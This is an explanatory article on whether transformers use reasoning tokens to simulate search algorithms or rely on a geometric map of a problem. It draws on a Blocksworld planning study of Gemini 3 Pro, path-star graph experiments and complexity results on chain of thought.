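# Do reasoning tokens let transformers run an algorithm step by step, or do models navigate a stored map of the problem?

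## Reasoning tokens, path-finding and the two explanations

Reasoning tokens are text that a language model generates before its final answer and can read back as it continues. They are also called chain of thought or thinking tokens, and the whole sequence a model writes for one problem is its trace. Developers first obtained such text by prompting ordinary models to think out loud. They now train models to produce it at length, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that the reasoning text itself usually earns no reward. Training then shapes the text only through what it contributes to the answer.

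Models that reason in this way can solve long planning problems and find routes through large networks. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, April 2026) considers two explanations of how they do it. The first is that the written tokens carry out a search procedure one step at a time. The second is that the model holds something like a map of the whole problem and reads the route off it. Stating either explanation precisely requires some background on how these models compute and on a small graph puzzle that researchers use to test them.

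### Inside a transformer

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, neural networks that work on tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In the puzzles below, a single token can name a node (a point in a network). A transformer uses a learned table to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. A node vector is the vector for a node's name. The original 2017 transformer used 512 numbers per token.

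The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. The stack has 12 to 96 layers or more, according to *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). The model uses the vector at the top to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the stack again for the next.

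A layer has two main parts. A feedforward network works on each token's vector separately. Attention moves information between tokens, and most of what follows depends on it. For every token, an attention unit computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of token *i* with the key of each token *j* up to and including *i*:

score(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*

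*d* is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The dot product on top is large when the query and key point the same way. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. If one key matches the query far better than the rest, the output is close to that token's value.

Attention therefore works as a lookup by content. Suppose a prompt lists hundreds of links in a network in no particular order, including "7 → 1", and the model has to find which node leads to 1. Once an earlier layer has combined each node with its partner in the link, a query built from "1" can match the right entry and retrieve "7", wherever the link is in the list. The layer scores all the keys at once, so it doesn't have to scan the list from top to bottom.

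The model stores its keys and values in the KV cache. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores the keys and values of every token at every layer. It then processes one new token at a time, adds that token's keys and values to the cache, and compares the new query with all the cached keys. Earlier computation stays available however long the text becomes, but the model does not revise it. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the entries for the first link in a list contain nothing about the links that follow.

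### Why a written token allows more work

A serial step is a computation that needs the result of the one before it. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, and it uses the same number to produce each new token, however hard the problem is. Thousands of lookups can run in parallel within a layer, but a lookup that depends on another's result must happen in a higher layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent lookups the model can do in sequence when producing a new token.

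Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this limit precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break the network into elementary operations on one or two numbers and measure the longest chain in which each operation needs the previous result. For a transformer with *L* layers, vectors of *D* numbers and a text of *T* tokens, the length of this chain grows no faster than *L*(log *T* + log *D*). Their upper bound rises only 2.6-fold, from 4,490 operations to 11,662, between the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, with about one billion parameters, and the largest, with 27 billion.

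This was still true in late 2026, with some exceptions. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that depth in open-weight models closely tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly over recent years. The exceptions they discuss include looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, and latent-reasoning designs, which feed internal vectors back into the model without turning them into text. Companies do not publish the depth of their closed models, but OpenAI's chief scientist has said that its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth.

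In a standard transformer, information moves up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones. The lower layers cannot use what the top layer has computed until the model writes a token that expresses it. That token then passes through every layer and can attend at each one to the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, so the new computation builds on the last. A model with 60 layers that writes 200 reasoning tokens can therefore run up to 12,000 layers of computation in series.

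A single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 entries carries less than 17 bits, but that is enough to identify a node, and a model can write many tokens. Korbak and colleagues describe reasoning text as working memory because it holds intermediate results that later computation needs.

### A small graph with one hard decision

A graph is a set of nodes and the links between them, and following one link is a hop. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, designed a very simple kind, the path-star graph, to test whether a model can look ahead. It has a root node with several separate, equally long paths leading out of it. With three branches of three nodes each, and 0 as the root, it might look like this:

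```
0 → 4 → 9 → 2
0 → 7 → 1 → 5
0 → 3 → 8 → 6
```

In place of this drawing, the model's prompt lists the nine links in random order, such as 1→5, 0→3, 9→2, 8→6, 0→7, 4→9, 3→8, 0→4, 7→1, followed by the root and one leaf (a node at the end of a branch). If the leaf is 5, the correct answer is 0, 7, 1, 5.

After 7 there is only one possible next node, and one lookup finds it; the same is true after 1. The hard part is the branch choice, which here means picking 7 at the root. The root links to 4, 7 and 3, and nothing about those links shows which one leads to 5. The path is easy to trace backwards, since only 1 leads to 5, only 7 leads to 1, and only the root leads to 7. But each of these lookups needs the result of the one before, and the answer has to start from the root. A model that must answer at once therefore has to work through the whole chain before it writes its first node. With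 reasoning tokens, it can write "5, 1, 7, 0" first and then reverse it.

Three lookups would fit easily into a dozen layers, so depth alone does not explain why models struggle with such a small graph. The other reason is training. When a model learns to predict each next token, it is given the correct tokens before it. It soon learns to produce 1 after 7 and 5 after 1 by single lookups, and those tokens then provide no further training signal. Only the branch choice is left to learn, and there a procedure with one faulty lookup scores no better than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models did end up guessing. With *d* branches, they were right about one time in *d*, even after fitting 200,000 training examples perfectly. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, later showed that changes to the training let models of the same general type solve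 the task.

Bohnet and colleagues treated Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle about stacks of blocks, as a path-star problem. The table is the root and each stack is a branch. The prompt lists which block sits on which, in scrambled order.

Depth-first search is a standard procedure for finding a path when the right branch is unknown. It follows one branch until it reaches a dead end, then backs up to the most recent node that still has an untried link and continues from there.

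Breadth-first search visits every node one hop from the start, then every node two hops away, and so on. It keeps a list of the nodes it has reached but not yet explored. Because it never visits a farther node before a nearer one, the first path it finds to a node is a shortest one.

In the drawing above, depth-first search from the root might visit 4, 9, 2, 7, 1 and then 5, while breadth-first search would need eight visits to reach 5. Both procedures have to store a changing state, such as the current node and the options still open, and the number of steps isn't known in advance. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines search in general by the fact that both the next step and the decision to stop depend on the results of earlier steps. A fixed stack of layers is badly suited to this, but a model that writes reasoning tokens can continue until the search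 is done.

### Problems in the prompt and problems in the weights

Researchers have given models path-finding problems in two ways. In an in-context problem, the prompt contains the facts. Bachmann and Nagarajan's puzzle is an example, as is Blocksworld as the DeepMind group used it. Every example is a new graph whose links the model has never seen.

In an in-weights problem, the model learned the facts during training and stores them in its weights. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, turned the path-star puzzle into an in-weights problem. They trained a model on every link of a single very large graph, one link at a time, and on complete paths to some of the leaves. Each test prompt was just a leaf, with no list of links, and the full path to that leaf had not appeared in training. A question about the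 route between two stations on a famous underground railway is also an in-weights problem, at least for a model trained on a lot of text about that railway.

If a graph stays the same throughout training, many small weight updates can gradually move the embedding of node 7 closer to those of its neighbours, 1 and 5. In an in-context problem, node 7 may lead to 1 in one prompt and to 4 in the next, so its embedding cannot record its place in the graph. Any map would have to form in the vectors that the layers compute as they process the prompt, while the weights stay fixed. Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn against applying conclusions from one setting to the other, and complain that researchers rarely make the distinction explicit.

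Real tasks often mix the two. Blocksworld appears many times in a large model's training data, so the model can recall from its weights that a block must be clear before it can be moved. But it must get the arrangement of blocks in a given puzzle from the prompt.

### The explanations

Under the algorithmic simulation hypothesis, reasoning tokens store the changing state of a procedure, such as a search, and each stretch of tokens carries out the next step. To reach node 5, the model would look up what leads to 5 and write "1", use that token to look up what leads to 1 and write "7", and continue until it reaches the root. Each step needs only a lookup that attention can do within a few layers, and the text provides the memory that the layers lack. Bohnet and colleagues describe the tokens in this view as a working memory that the model uses to run a depth-first traversal of the tower containing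 the target block. If the hypothesis is right, the model should fail on any problem too long for its layers when the reasoning text is missing or contains a wrong node.

The geometric memory hypothesis is that the model stores the graph by positioning node vectors to reflect how close nodes are over many links, including nodes it has never seen together. The usual alternative is associative memory, a lookup table of directly linked pairs in which the node vectors carry no information about the graph. With a geometric memory, the vectors for 7, 1 and 5 would lie close together, and those for the other two branches would lie elsewhere. The model could then choose a branch in a single comparison, by picking whichever of the three nodes next to the root has the vector nearest to that of 5. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that a model might build such a geometry in its KV cache as it reads the prompt,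 though they add that researchers had observed it only for graphs learned in training. They wanted to explain how the model finds the right blocks in a scrambled list without going through all of it. Attention can already retrieve a single link that way, so the geometric hypothesis is distinctive in claiming that the model can skip the chain of links.

Both explanations can be true, and Bohnet and colleagues call them "competing yet potentially complementary". A model might use a stored map to choose the branch, then write out the nodes along it one by one because the plan has to list them anyway. Or it might search in text and use a rough map to decide which branch to try first. The right explanation could also differ between in-context and in-weights problems.

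A third possibility is that the model searches inside its layers rather than in the text. One layer could bring the information "1" to the token for 5, a higher layer could use that to fetch "7", and the model could begin its answer correctly without having written any reasoning. This requires only a table of links, not a map. The number of layers limits how long a chain the model can follow. At one hop per layer, a model with a hundred layers could easily follow a chain of three, but not one of several hundred.

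This makes a trace hard to interpret. If a model writes that 5 comes from 1, 1 from 7 and 7 from the root, it may be searching as it writes, or it could equally have written those steps after its layers had arrived at 7 in some other way.

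## The Blocksworld study that posed the question

In Blocksworld, a robot hand rearranges labelled blocks. *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests for language models, gives the rules in plain English. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, unstack a block from the one beneath it, or stack a block on another. It can hold only one block at a time and can take only a clear block, one with nothing on top. A plan is a list of these actions that turns the starting arrangement into the goal. An optimal plan has as few actions as possible.

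Finding a plan that works is easy, because one can always put every block on the table and build the goal from the bottom up. Bohnet and colleagues wanted to know whether frontier models fall back on simple, wasteful strategies like this or find the shortest plan. They focused on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with its reasoning set to high.

### Towers as branches

The smallest problem in one of their series has 50 blocks in six towers. The prompt lists facts such as "b34 is on b3" in scrambled order, and the goal is a single fact, that b3 is on b16. Drawn as branches of a path-star graph with the table as the root, the two towers that matter are:

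```
table → b3 → b34 → b26 → b50 → b46 → b15 → b14 → b37
table → b38 → b30 → b31 → b16 → b21 → b49 → b2
```

Seven blocks lie on b3 and three on b16. Removing each of them takes two actions, an unstack and a put-down. The hand then picks up b3 and stacks it on b16, while b16 stays where it is. The optimal plan therefore has 2(7 + 3) + 2(2 − 1) = 22 steps. More generally, if a problem has *s* goal blocks in separate towers, and *d*ᵢ blocks lie on goal block *i*, the shortest plan for stacking them into one tower has this length:

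*C* = 2(*d*₁ + … + *d*ₛ) + 2(*s* − 1)

The hard decision is the first move. Six blocks are clear, one at the top of each tower, and an optimal plan has to begin with b37 or b2. The facts about b37 don't show that b3 is seven blocks below it. The model has to follow the links up from b3, or down from each clear block in turn, or know in some other way which blocks are in the same tower. This is the same as the branch choice, except that the model has to find the leaf end of a branch.

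The problem is much larger for a planner with no built-in knowledge of towers. In the starting position, it can lift any of six blocks and place that block on the table, on one of the five other towers or back where it came from. That makes 42 possibilities for the first move. The shortest plan has eleven moves, so a blind search could involve more than 10¹⁷ sequences.

### The four series and their results

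Bohnet and colleagues made the problem harder in four ways. In High Towers there are twelve towers and one goal block, but the towers grow from about 10 blocks to nearly 1,000. In Harvest the towers stay between 5 and 8 blocks high and each contributes one goal block, but the number of towers rises from 4 to 207. Interleaved Harvest takes two goal blocks from each tower. The Grand Challenge increases everything at once, from 6 towers and 2 goal blocks to 98 towers, each more than 50 blocks high, and 21 goal blocks.

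They compared the model with two classical planners, programs that receive a formal description of any puzzle and search for a plan. LAMA accepts any valid plan. A\* with the LM-Cut heuristic keeps searching until it can guarantee that its plan is the shortest. Each had 60 seconds per problem. The appendix gives these counts:

| Series | Problems | Gemini 3 Pro: valid plans | Of these, optimal | Gemini 3 Pro, graph version: valid plans | LAMA: valid plans |
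|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 14 | 2 |
| Harvest | 43 | 14 | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| Interleaved Harvest | 50 | 18 | 5 | not reported | 10 |
| Grand Challenge | 33 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 7 |

In its best High Towers result, the model dug out a block from under 309 others in 619 steps, with no wasted steps. In its best Harvest result, it found an optimal plan of 766 steps for 104 goal blocks. The largest Harvest problem LAMA solved had 24 goal blocks, and its plan took 284 steps when 188 would have been enough.

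The main text describes these results more favourably than the appendix justifies. Bohnet and colleagues write that both classical planners reach their limit at about 25 goal blocks. That is right for LAMA, but A\* with LM-Cut solved none of the Harvest problems, not even the one with four goal blocks. Across all four series, it solved only the smallest High Towers problem, which takes five steps, so its results don't show where the problems become hard.

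They also write that when the model succeeds in the Harvest series, it stays strictly on the optimal bound. Every valid plan was optimal in High Towers and the Grand Challenge, but in Harvest five of the 14 valid plans were too long, including one that took 456 steps when 268 would have been enough. The main text later gives a figure of 21% optimal, which is the nine optimal plans as a share of all 43 problems.

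In Interleaved Harvest, the towers are no longer independent, and the model reaches one goal block on the way to another. An optimal plan stacks the upper block directly onto the new tower instead of leaving it on the table. Only 10% of the model's plans were optimal, and most of its other valid plans were 25 to 35% longer than optimal. All 13 of those longer plans had more than two extra actions per tower, so leaving the upper goal blocks on the table cannot account for all the extra actions. Bohnet and colleagues report an overall success rate of about 58% and say that it matches ordinary Harvest, but their counts give 36% for Interleaved Harvest and 33% for Harvest.

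With 8 and 10 towers, LAMA found optimal plans of 84 and 106 steps, while Gemini 3 Pro needed 110 and 132. This contradicts the study's claim that LAMA's plans were consistently less efficient than the model's. Gemini 3 Pro was more efficient from 12 towers on, and it solved eight problems that were too large for LAMA.

Bohnet and colleagues describe a binary shift from perfect optimality to complete failure, and take it as a sign of a strict limit on working memory or simulation. Some of the failures do look like a collapse, such as a 16-step answer to a problem that needs 1,614. But ten of the 20 failed High Towers plans listed in the appendix for the blocks version have exactly the optimal number of steps, and three more are two steps short. A model that had lost track of the problem would be unlikely to get the length right, so these look like nearly correct plans with a mistake somewhere.

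Slips would also explain why successes and failures alternate over a wide range of sizes, because a plan is valid only if every step is. If each step had one chance in 700 of going wrong, about half of all 500-step plans would fail, even if the model had no fixed size limit. Such slips could occur whether the model runs an algorithm step by step or navigates a stored map.

### The puzzle without the blocks

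Because a model might have memorised from its training data how to play Blocksworld, Bohnet and colleagues rewrote their problems as an abstract exercise in editing a graph. The table became a root node R, and the hand became a "transfer node" T that can hold one link. The four actions became detaching a leaf from its parent, detaching it from the root, attaching it to another leaf, and attaching it to the root. Each step of a plan in one version translates into a step in the other.

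Gemini 3 Pro did about as well on the graphs as on the blocks, but it often solved different problems. In the Grand Challenge it failed on the smallest graph, the 22-step problem above, although its answer had the right number of steps. It solved the largest graph, which has more than 5,000 nodes and needs 1,284 steps. In Harvest most of the valid graph plans were longer than necessary, usually by exactly two steps, which is equivalent to one unnecessary move.

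The rewrite makes it unlikely that the model depends on words such as "stack" or on familiar facts about gravity. But the prompt still describes a hierarchical data structure with roots, parents, children and leaves, which arguably makes the branches more explicit than in the original. A model could also recognise the original puzzle and translate the prompt back into it.

In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used a harsher disguise, replacing every name in the formal description with a random string. This makes no difference to a classical planner. On 45 Blocksworld problems, DeepSeek R1 fell from 19 solved to 3 and GPT-5 from 21 to 12, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 21 to 28. Across all the puzzles tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved slightly fewer problems in disguise and used many more reasoning tokens. In a later version of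 the paper, which adds Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, they report that a model recognised Blocksworld behind the random names. Good performance on a disguised puzzle therefore does not show that the model worked out a strategy without prior knowledge of the puzzle.

### What it means to beat a planner

Bohnet and colleagues consider it striking that the model finds optimal plans where both kinds of classical search fail, and they write in their abstract of bypassing "exponential combinatorial complexity". Whether the model had to bypass that complexity depends on the problems it was given.

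Gupta and Nau (1992) proved in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that finding an optimal Blocksworld plan is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They traced the difficulty to situations they call deadlocks. In the simplest deadlock, a block has to move but must end up above a block that it is already above, so it has to go somewhere else in the meantime. In larger deadlocks, several blocks are in each other's way, and the planner has to work out which to put on the table first. Without deadlocks, a greedy method always finds an optimal plan, in time that grows with the cube of the problem's size. It moves a block to its final place whenever it can, and otherwise moves an obstructing block to the table.

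The standard DeepMind problems have no deadlocks. Each goal block starts in its own tower, so no goal block is above another, and the remaining blocks can go on the table. Bohnet and colleagues arranged the goals this way so that they could calculate the optimal length with a formula, and they list the restriction among their limitations. They attribute the model's success to splitting the problem into independent towers and solving them one after another. Someone who notices the towers can solve the 22-step example by following seven links from b3 and three from b16, without searching the huge number of possible sequences.

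General planners are therefore a weak baseline. In the 1990s, programs written for Blocksworld found near-optimal plans for ten thousand blocks in a second. Planners can also learn the structure of a puzzle. In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026), a learned search solved all 90 Blocksworld tasks, while the general planner LAMA solved 61.

The 60-second limit also matters. Corrêa and colleagues gave LAMA 30 minutes per task on one processor core and tested it on 360 new problems from eight puzzles modelled on a planning competition. GPT-5 solved 205, LAMA 204, DeepSeek R1 157 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 155. On the 45 Blocksworld problems, which had up to 477 blocks, LAMA solved 28, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 21. Models have since improved, and in the later version of the paper Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems, compared with 234 for the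 best classical planner. Frontier models can therefore plan well across a range of puzzles, a broader result than the DeepMind group's, but these scores are not evidence of how they plan.

Long plans can mislead in the same way. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) calls length a poor proxy for difficulty, because a long plan may only repeat a simple pattern. In High Towers, an extreme case, a 619-step plan contains one hard decision, which of twelve clear blocks to lift first, and every later step in the tower follows from a single lookup. The plan itself also records how far the model has got, even if the model writes no reasoning first.

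The optimal plans are still good evidence that a model can identify the relevant towers, since an optimal plan leaves the others alone and a model that unstacked everything would never produce one. Corrêa and colleagues report that a model often clears everything onto the table first, which avoids the branch choice because it can move any clear block. But in its largest optimal Grand Challenge plan for the blocks version, Gemini 3 Pro picked out the right 12 towers from 52. It must have some way of connecting a buried block with the top of its tower, and the two explanations differ on what that is.

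### The case for each explanation

Bohnet and colleagues base their case for algorithmic simulation mainly on the model's written reasoning. For the 22-step problem, the published reasoning begins with a plan to follow the dependencies "step by step". The model then writes that b34 is on b3 and that tracing will start there. It lists the seven blocks above b3 and the three above b16, turns the two lists into actions and checks the result. Bohnet and colleagues add that the number of reasoning tokens grows in proportion to the length of the optimal plan, at about 47 tokens per step.

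The Blocksworld study uses "simulation" to mean keeping track of which facts are true after each action, such as which blocks have become clear. The alternative is a script, a fixed routine that the model repeats without tracking anything. The study favors simulation as the closer description because the model handles new and very deep arrangements, but concedes that it cannot rule out repetition of a pattern. For a tower with one goal block, simulation and a script would produce the same plan.

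Tests on newer open models give the simulation view some indirect support. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families 1,040 questions about eight parts of planning. Larger size and longer reasoning improved the models' judgments of whether an action is possible now and what it would change, which a simulation has to work out at each step. Neither helped much with questions about the whole space of possibilities, such as whether a goal can be reached at all.

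Huang and colleagues also had models keep files of the states they had visited, the options still open and the dead ends, as a search procedure would. This setup did not improve overall accuracy over ordinary reasoning in seven of the eight models that could use it. Reasoning text evidently helps a model update a state without making it good at search. The models had at most 27 billion parameters, however, so the result may not hold for Gemini 3 Pro.

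The case for a geometric memory is weaker, and none of the Blocksworld experiments measures a geometry. Bohnet and colleagues base it partly on the puzzle of how the model finds the right links in a shuffled list, but attention can explain this without a map. They also cite the path-star result of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, which concerns a problem stored in the model's weights rather than given in the prompt.

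In the study's abstract, the researchers report evidence for both hypotheses. In the discussion, they conclude that the evidence "strongly supports" serial simulation, but they leave open whether a geometry also speeds up retrieval, which they say can't be settled without access to the model's internal activations. The discussion is the better guide, because the results give a reason to look for such a geometry but don't establish that it exists.

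Their evidence for simulation has a gap too, because nobody outside Google can read the model's full reasoning trace. According to Google's developer documentation, users receive only summaries of the raw thoughts, although the reported token count covers the thoughts in full. Bohnet and colleagues used this public interface, so they could measure the length of the full trace but read only a summary of it, a limitation they acknowledge.

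In the 22-step example, the summary leaves out the part that matters, between the first link, b34 on b3, and a finished list that begins with b37, at the far end of the tower. To put b37 first, the model must already have connected it with b3. Bohnet and colleagues suppose that it did this through repeated lookups in the omitted text. It may have, but a large model could also make the seven hops within its layers, and using a stored map would produce the same list.

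The High Towers results narrow this down a little. If each layer follows one link, a transformer of ordinary depth could not follow 309 links before writing anything, and guessing among twelve towers would rarely give the right answer. Yet Gemini 3 Pro solved the first eight problems in the series, with towers up to about 150 blocks high. It must have either written the intermediate steps in its reasoning or found a way to follow many links at once.

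## How written steps can carry out a search

To reach a block under 309 others, Gemini 3 Pro had to connect it to the top of its tower, 309 links away. Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or circuitry a problem requires, gives fairly exact results on how much of this work a transformer's layers can do alone and how much more the model can do by writing out steps.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

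Theorists describe a transformer without reasoning tokens as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn some zeros and ones into a single zero or one. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The relevant class of problems, TC⁰, contains those that circuits of some fixed depth can solve for inputs of every length. The circuits may grow wider as the input grows, within limits. Their gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs one when more than half of its inputs are ones. Because many gates can work at once, these circuits finish in a fixed number of parallel steps, however long the input is. Adding up a long list of numbers is one such problem.

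Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, cite earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. A survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), finds that essentially all known results without reasoning tokens point the same way. If a widely held conjecture is true, TC⁰ excludes the problem of deciding whether a directed graph contains a path from one node to another. In that case, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the problem for graphs of every size if it answers immediately.

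The theorem only describes what happens as graphs keep growing, so it doesn't give the size at which a model with 60 layers should fail. It also covers graphs with forks, cycles and dead ends. A tower of blocks is much simpler, and a model can do surprisingly well on it with its layers alone.

### What writing adds

A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer with a finite set of internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, moving one cell left or right at each step. It can compute anything an ordinary program can, though often slowly. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that writes *t*(*n*) tokens after an input of length *n* can simulate *t*(*n*) steps of a Turing machine.

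Each token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of movement for one step, so the model doesn't need to store the tape itself. To take the next step, the model adds up the recorded moves to find where the head is now, then uses attention to find the last token that wrote to that cell. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a construction that does this with weights that take only three values, but the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of the longest computation's length.

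Finding a cell by its number takes some care, because the dot product of two plain numbers doesn't peak when they are equal. Merrill and Sabharwal turn each number *x* into a vector of length one:

φ(*x*) = (*x*, 1, −*x*, −1) / √(2(*x*² + 1))

The dot product of φ(*q*) and φ(*k*) is 1 if *q* = *k* and smaller otherwise, but the difference can be tiny. For 3 and 4 the dot product is 0.997, and for 309 and 310 it is only about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ less than 1. The proof therefore assumes that attention puts all its weight on the highest score and that numerical precision grows with the length of the text. Neither is true of real models, but this matters less when they look things up by name, because training can give names vectors that are far apart.

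The problems a model can solve depend heavily on how many steps it writes. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains very little and still can't decide whether a directed graph contains a given path (again assuming standard conjectures). Nwadike and colleagues object on similar grounds to experiments that give every problem the same three or five reasoning steps. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input length, the model can simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and no tape. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

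Optimal Blocksworld planning is NP-hard in general, so a trace of polynomial length can't guarantee the shortest plan in every case unless P = NP. But the greedy method fits within such a trace for the deadlock-free problems in the DeepMind study, so the theory doesn't imply that a model needs a shortcut around search there.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar result using circuits. A transformer of fixed depth that writes *T* tokens can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can, even if it stores each number with a fixed number of bits. They also trained transformers on four problems. Modular addition, which parallel computation handles easily, needed little depth and no reasoning tokens. On the other three problems (composing permutations, repeatedly squaring a number and evaluating a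 circuit), models without reasoning tokens needed many layers or failed, while models with them succeeded with a few layers.

A Turing machine is a poor model of the algorithms people write, because it has to move past everything in between to fetch an item from the far end of its memory. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) therefore directly simulates a Word RAM, an idealised computer that can read or write any memory cell in one step, as textbook algorithms assume. Simulating *t* steps of a Word RAM program through a Turing machine can take on the order of *t*² tokens. The direct simulation takes about *t* log²(*n* + *t*) tokens. If the program doesn't multiply or divide, it takes about *t* log(*n* + *t*), which is as short as a trace in ordinary tokens can be. For a million-step program without multiplication or division,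 that is roughly 20 million tokens instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors.

The trace in this simulation is a log of memory updates, each giving an address and its new value. The model reads a memory cell by attending to the latest entry for its address. This is much closer to how a reasoning trace might carry out a search, but the result doesn't yet cover an ordinary transformer writing ordinary tokens. The network must either get somewhat wider for longer computations, use vectors instead of words for its reasoning steps, or include a recurrent layer, which passes a running state from one token to the next.

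### Tracing a tower by lookup

The 22-step problem from the Blocksworld study shows what this involves in practice. The model has to find out what lies on top of b3. In some scrambled order, its prompt includes facts like these:

```
(on b50 b26)   (on b14 b15)   (on b34 b3)    (ontable b38)
(on b37 b14)   (on b31 b30)   (on b26 b34)   (on b46 b50)
(on b15 b46)   (on b16 b31)   (clear b37)    ...
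```

In (on b34 b3), b3 comes last, so an early layer can copy b34 to b3's position. The next layer can then give that position a key for the lower block, b3, and a value for the upper block, b34.

Now the model writes "b3" in its reasoning. The query from this new token matches the key for b3, attention returns b34, and the model writes "b34". That token supplies the next query, which matches (on b26 b34) and returns b26. The lookups continue through b50, b46, b15 and b14 to b37. The query for b37 returns the fact that it is clear, meaning no block is on top of it, so the trace ends there. Each lookup takes two or three layers, and the same process works for a tower of any height.

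To write the plan, the model has to start from b37 and work down. It can use the same facts in reverse, looking up the lower block from the upper one. If the model follows this procedure and mistakenly writes "b31" instead of "b34", the next lookup should return b16, and the trace should continue up the wrong tower.

Bohnet and colleagues present retrieval from the scrambled list as the hard part of identifying the right tower. How hard it is for attention depends on how clearly the right key stands out. Suppose there are *N* facts, and the right key scores higher than each of the others by a margin *m*. Softmax then gives the right fact this weight:

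1 / (1 + (*N* − 1)*e*⁻ᵐ)

With 50 facts and a margin of 10, the weight is 99.8%. With 5,000 facts, about as many as in the largest Grand Challenge problem, the same margin gives only 82%, but a margin of 15 brings it back to 99.8%. The margin only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of facts. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of facts, but they run in parallel and need no extra layers.

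So quickly finding the next block among thousands of shuffled facts is not evidence that a model has a map. Skipping links would be better evidence, but a model's layers can learn to do that without a map too.

### A depth-first search in two layers

Tracing a tower involves no choices, since each block has at most one block on top of it. A search also has to handle forks and dead ends. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das, 2026) gives explicit weights for a transformer that does this with only two layers. The second layer uses two attention heads, which work in parallel.

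The input has one token for each node, with the node's name and a list of its neighbours. Every token the model then generates stores:

- the current node and its neighbours
- its parent, the node from which the search first reached it
- the set of nodes visited so far
- a flag for moving forward or back, and some working space

The first layer counts the current node's unvisited neighbours, γ, and sets the flag to ReLU(γ) − ReLU(γ − 1), where ReLU(*x*) is *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. The flag is 1 if there is at least one unvisited neighbour and 0 if there are none.

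In the second layer, one head handles forward moves. Its query marks all the unvisited neighbours, and the head retrieves the first input token that matches. The model moves to that node, adds it to the visited set and records the old node as its parent. The other head acts only when the flag is 0. Its query is the parent's name, and the head retrieves the earliest generated token at which the parent was the current node. That token holds the parent's own parent, which the model will need if it backs up again. A conventional program would keep these nodes on a stack, but the model looks them up in the trace.

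On the small path-star graph from the introduction, with 0 as the root, the search begins like this:

| Move | Current node | Parent | Unvisited neighbours | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 3, 4, 7 | forward to 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 | forward to 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 6 | forward to 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | none | back to 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | none | back to 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | none | back to 0 |
| 6 | 0 | none | 4, 7 | forward to 4 |

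On move 3, the second head matches node 8 to the token from move 2, which records 3 as the parent of 8. The search reaches node 5 on move 15 and returns to the root on move 18, having crossed each of the nine links twice. In general, the number of moves grows in proportion to the number of nodes plus the number of links.

Dutta and colleagues also give a two-layer version of Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths and amounts to breadth-first search when all links have the same length. It takes one step fewer than the number of nodes, so it takes nine steps here. Attention picks the nearest unvisited node in one operation, and the model never has to backtrack. Two models could therefore search the same graph faithfully and produce traces of very different lengths.

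The form of the generated tokens limits what these constructions show about written reasoning. Each token is a long vector, with 6*n* + 3 numbers for a depth-first search of *n* nodes, and the model feeds the whole vector back into itself, whereas a model that writes text passes on little more than a node's name.

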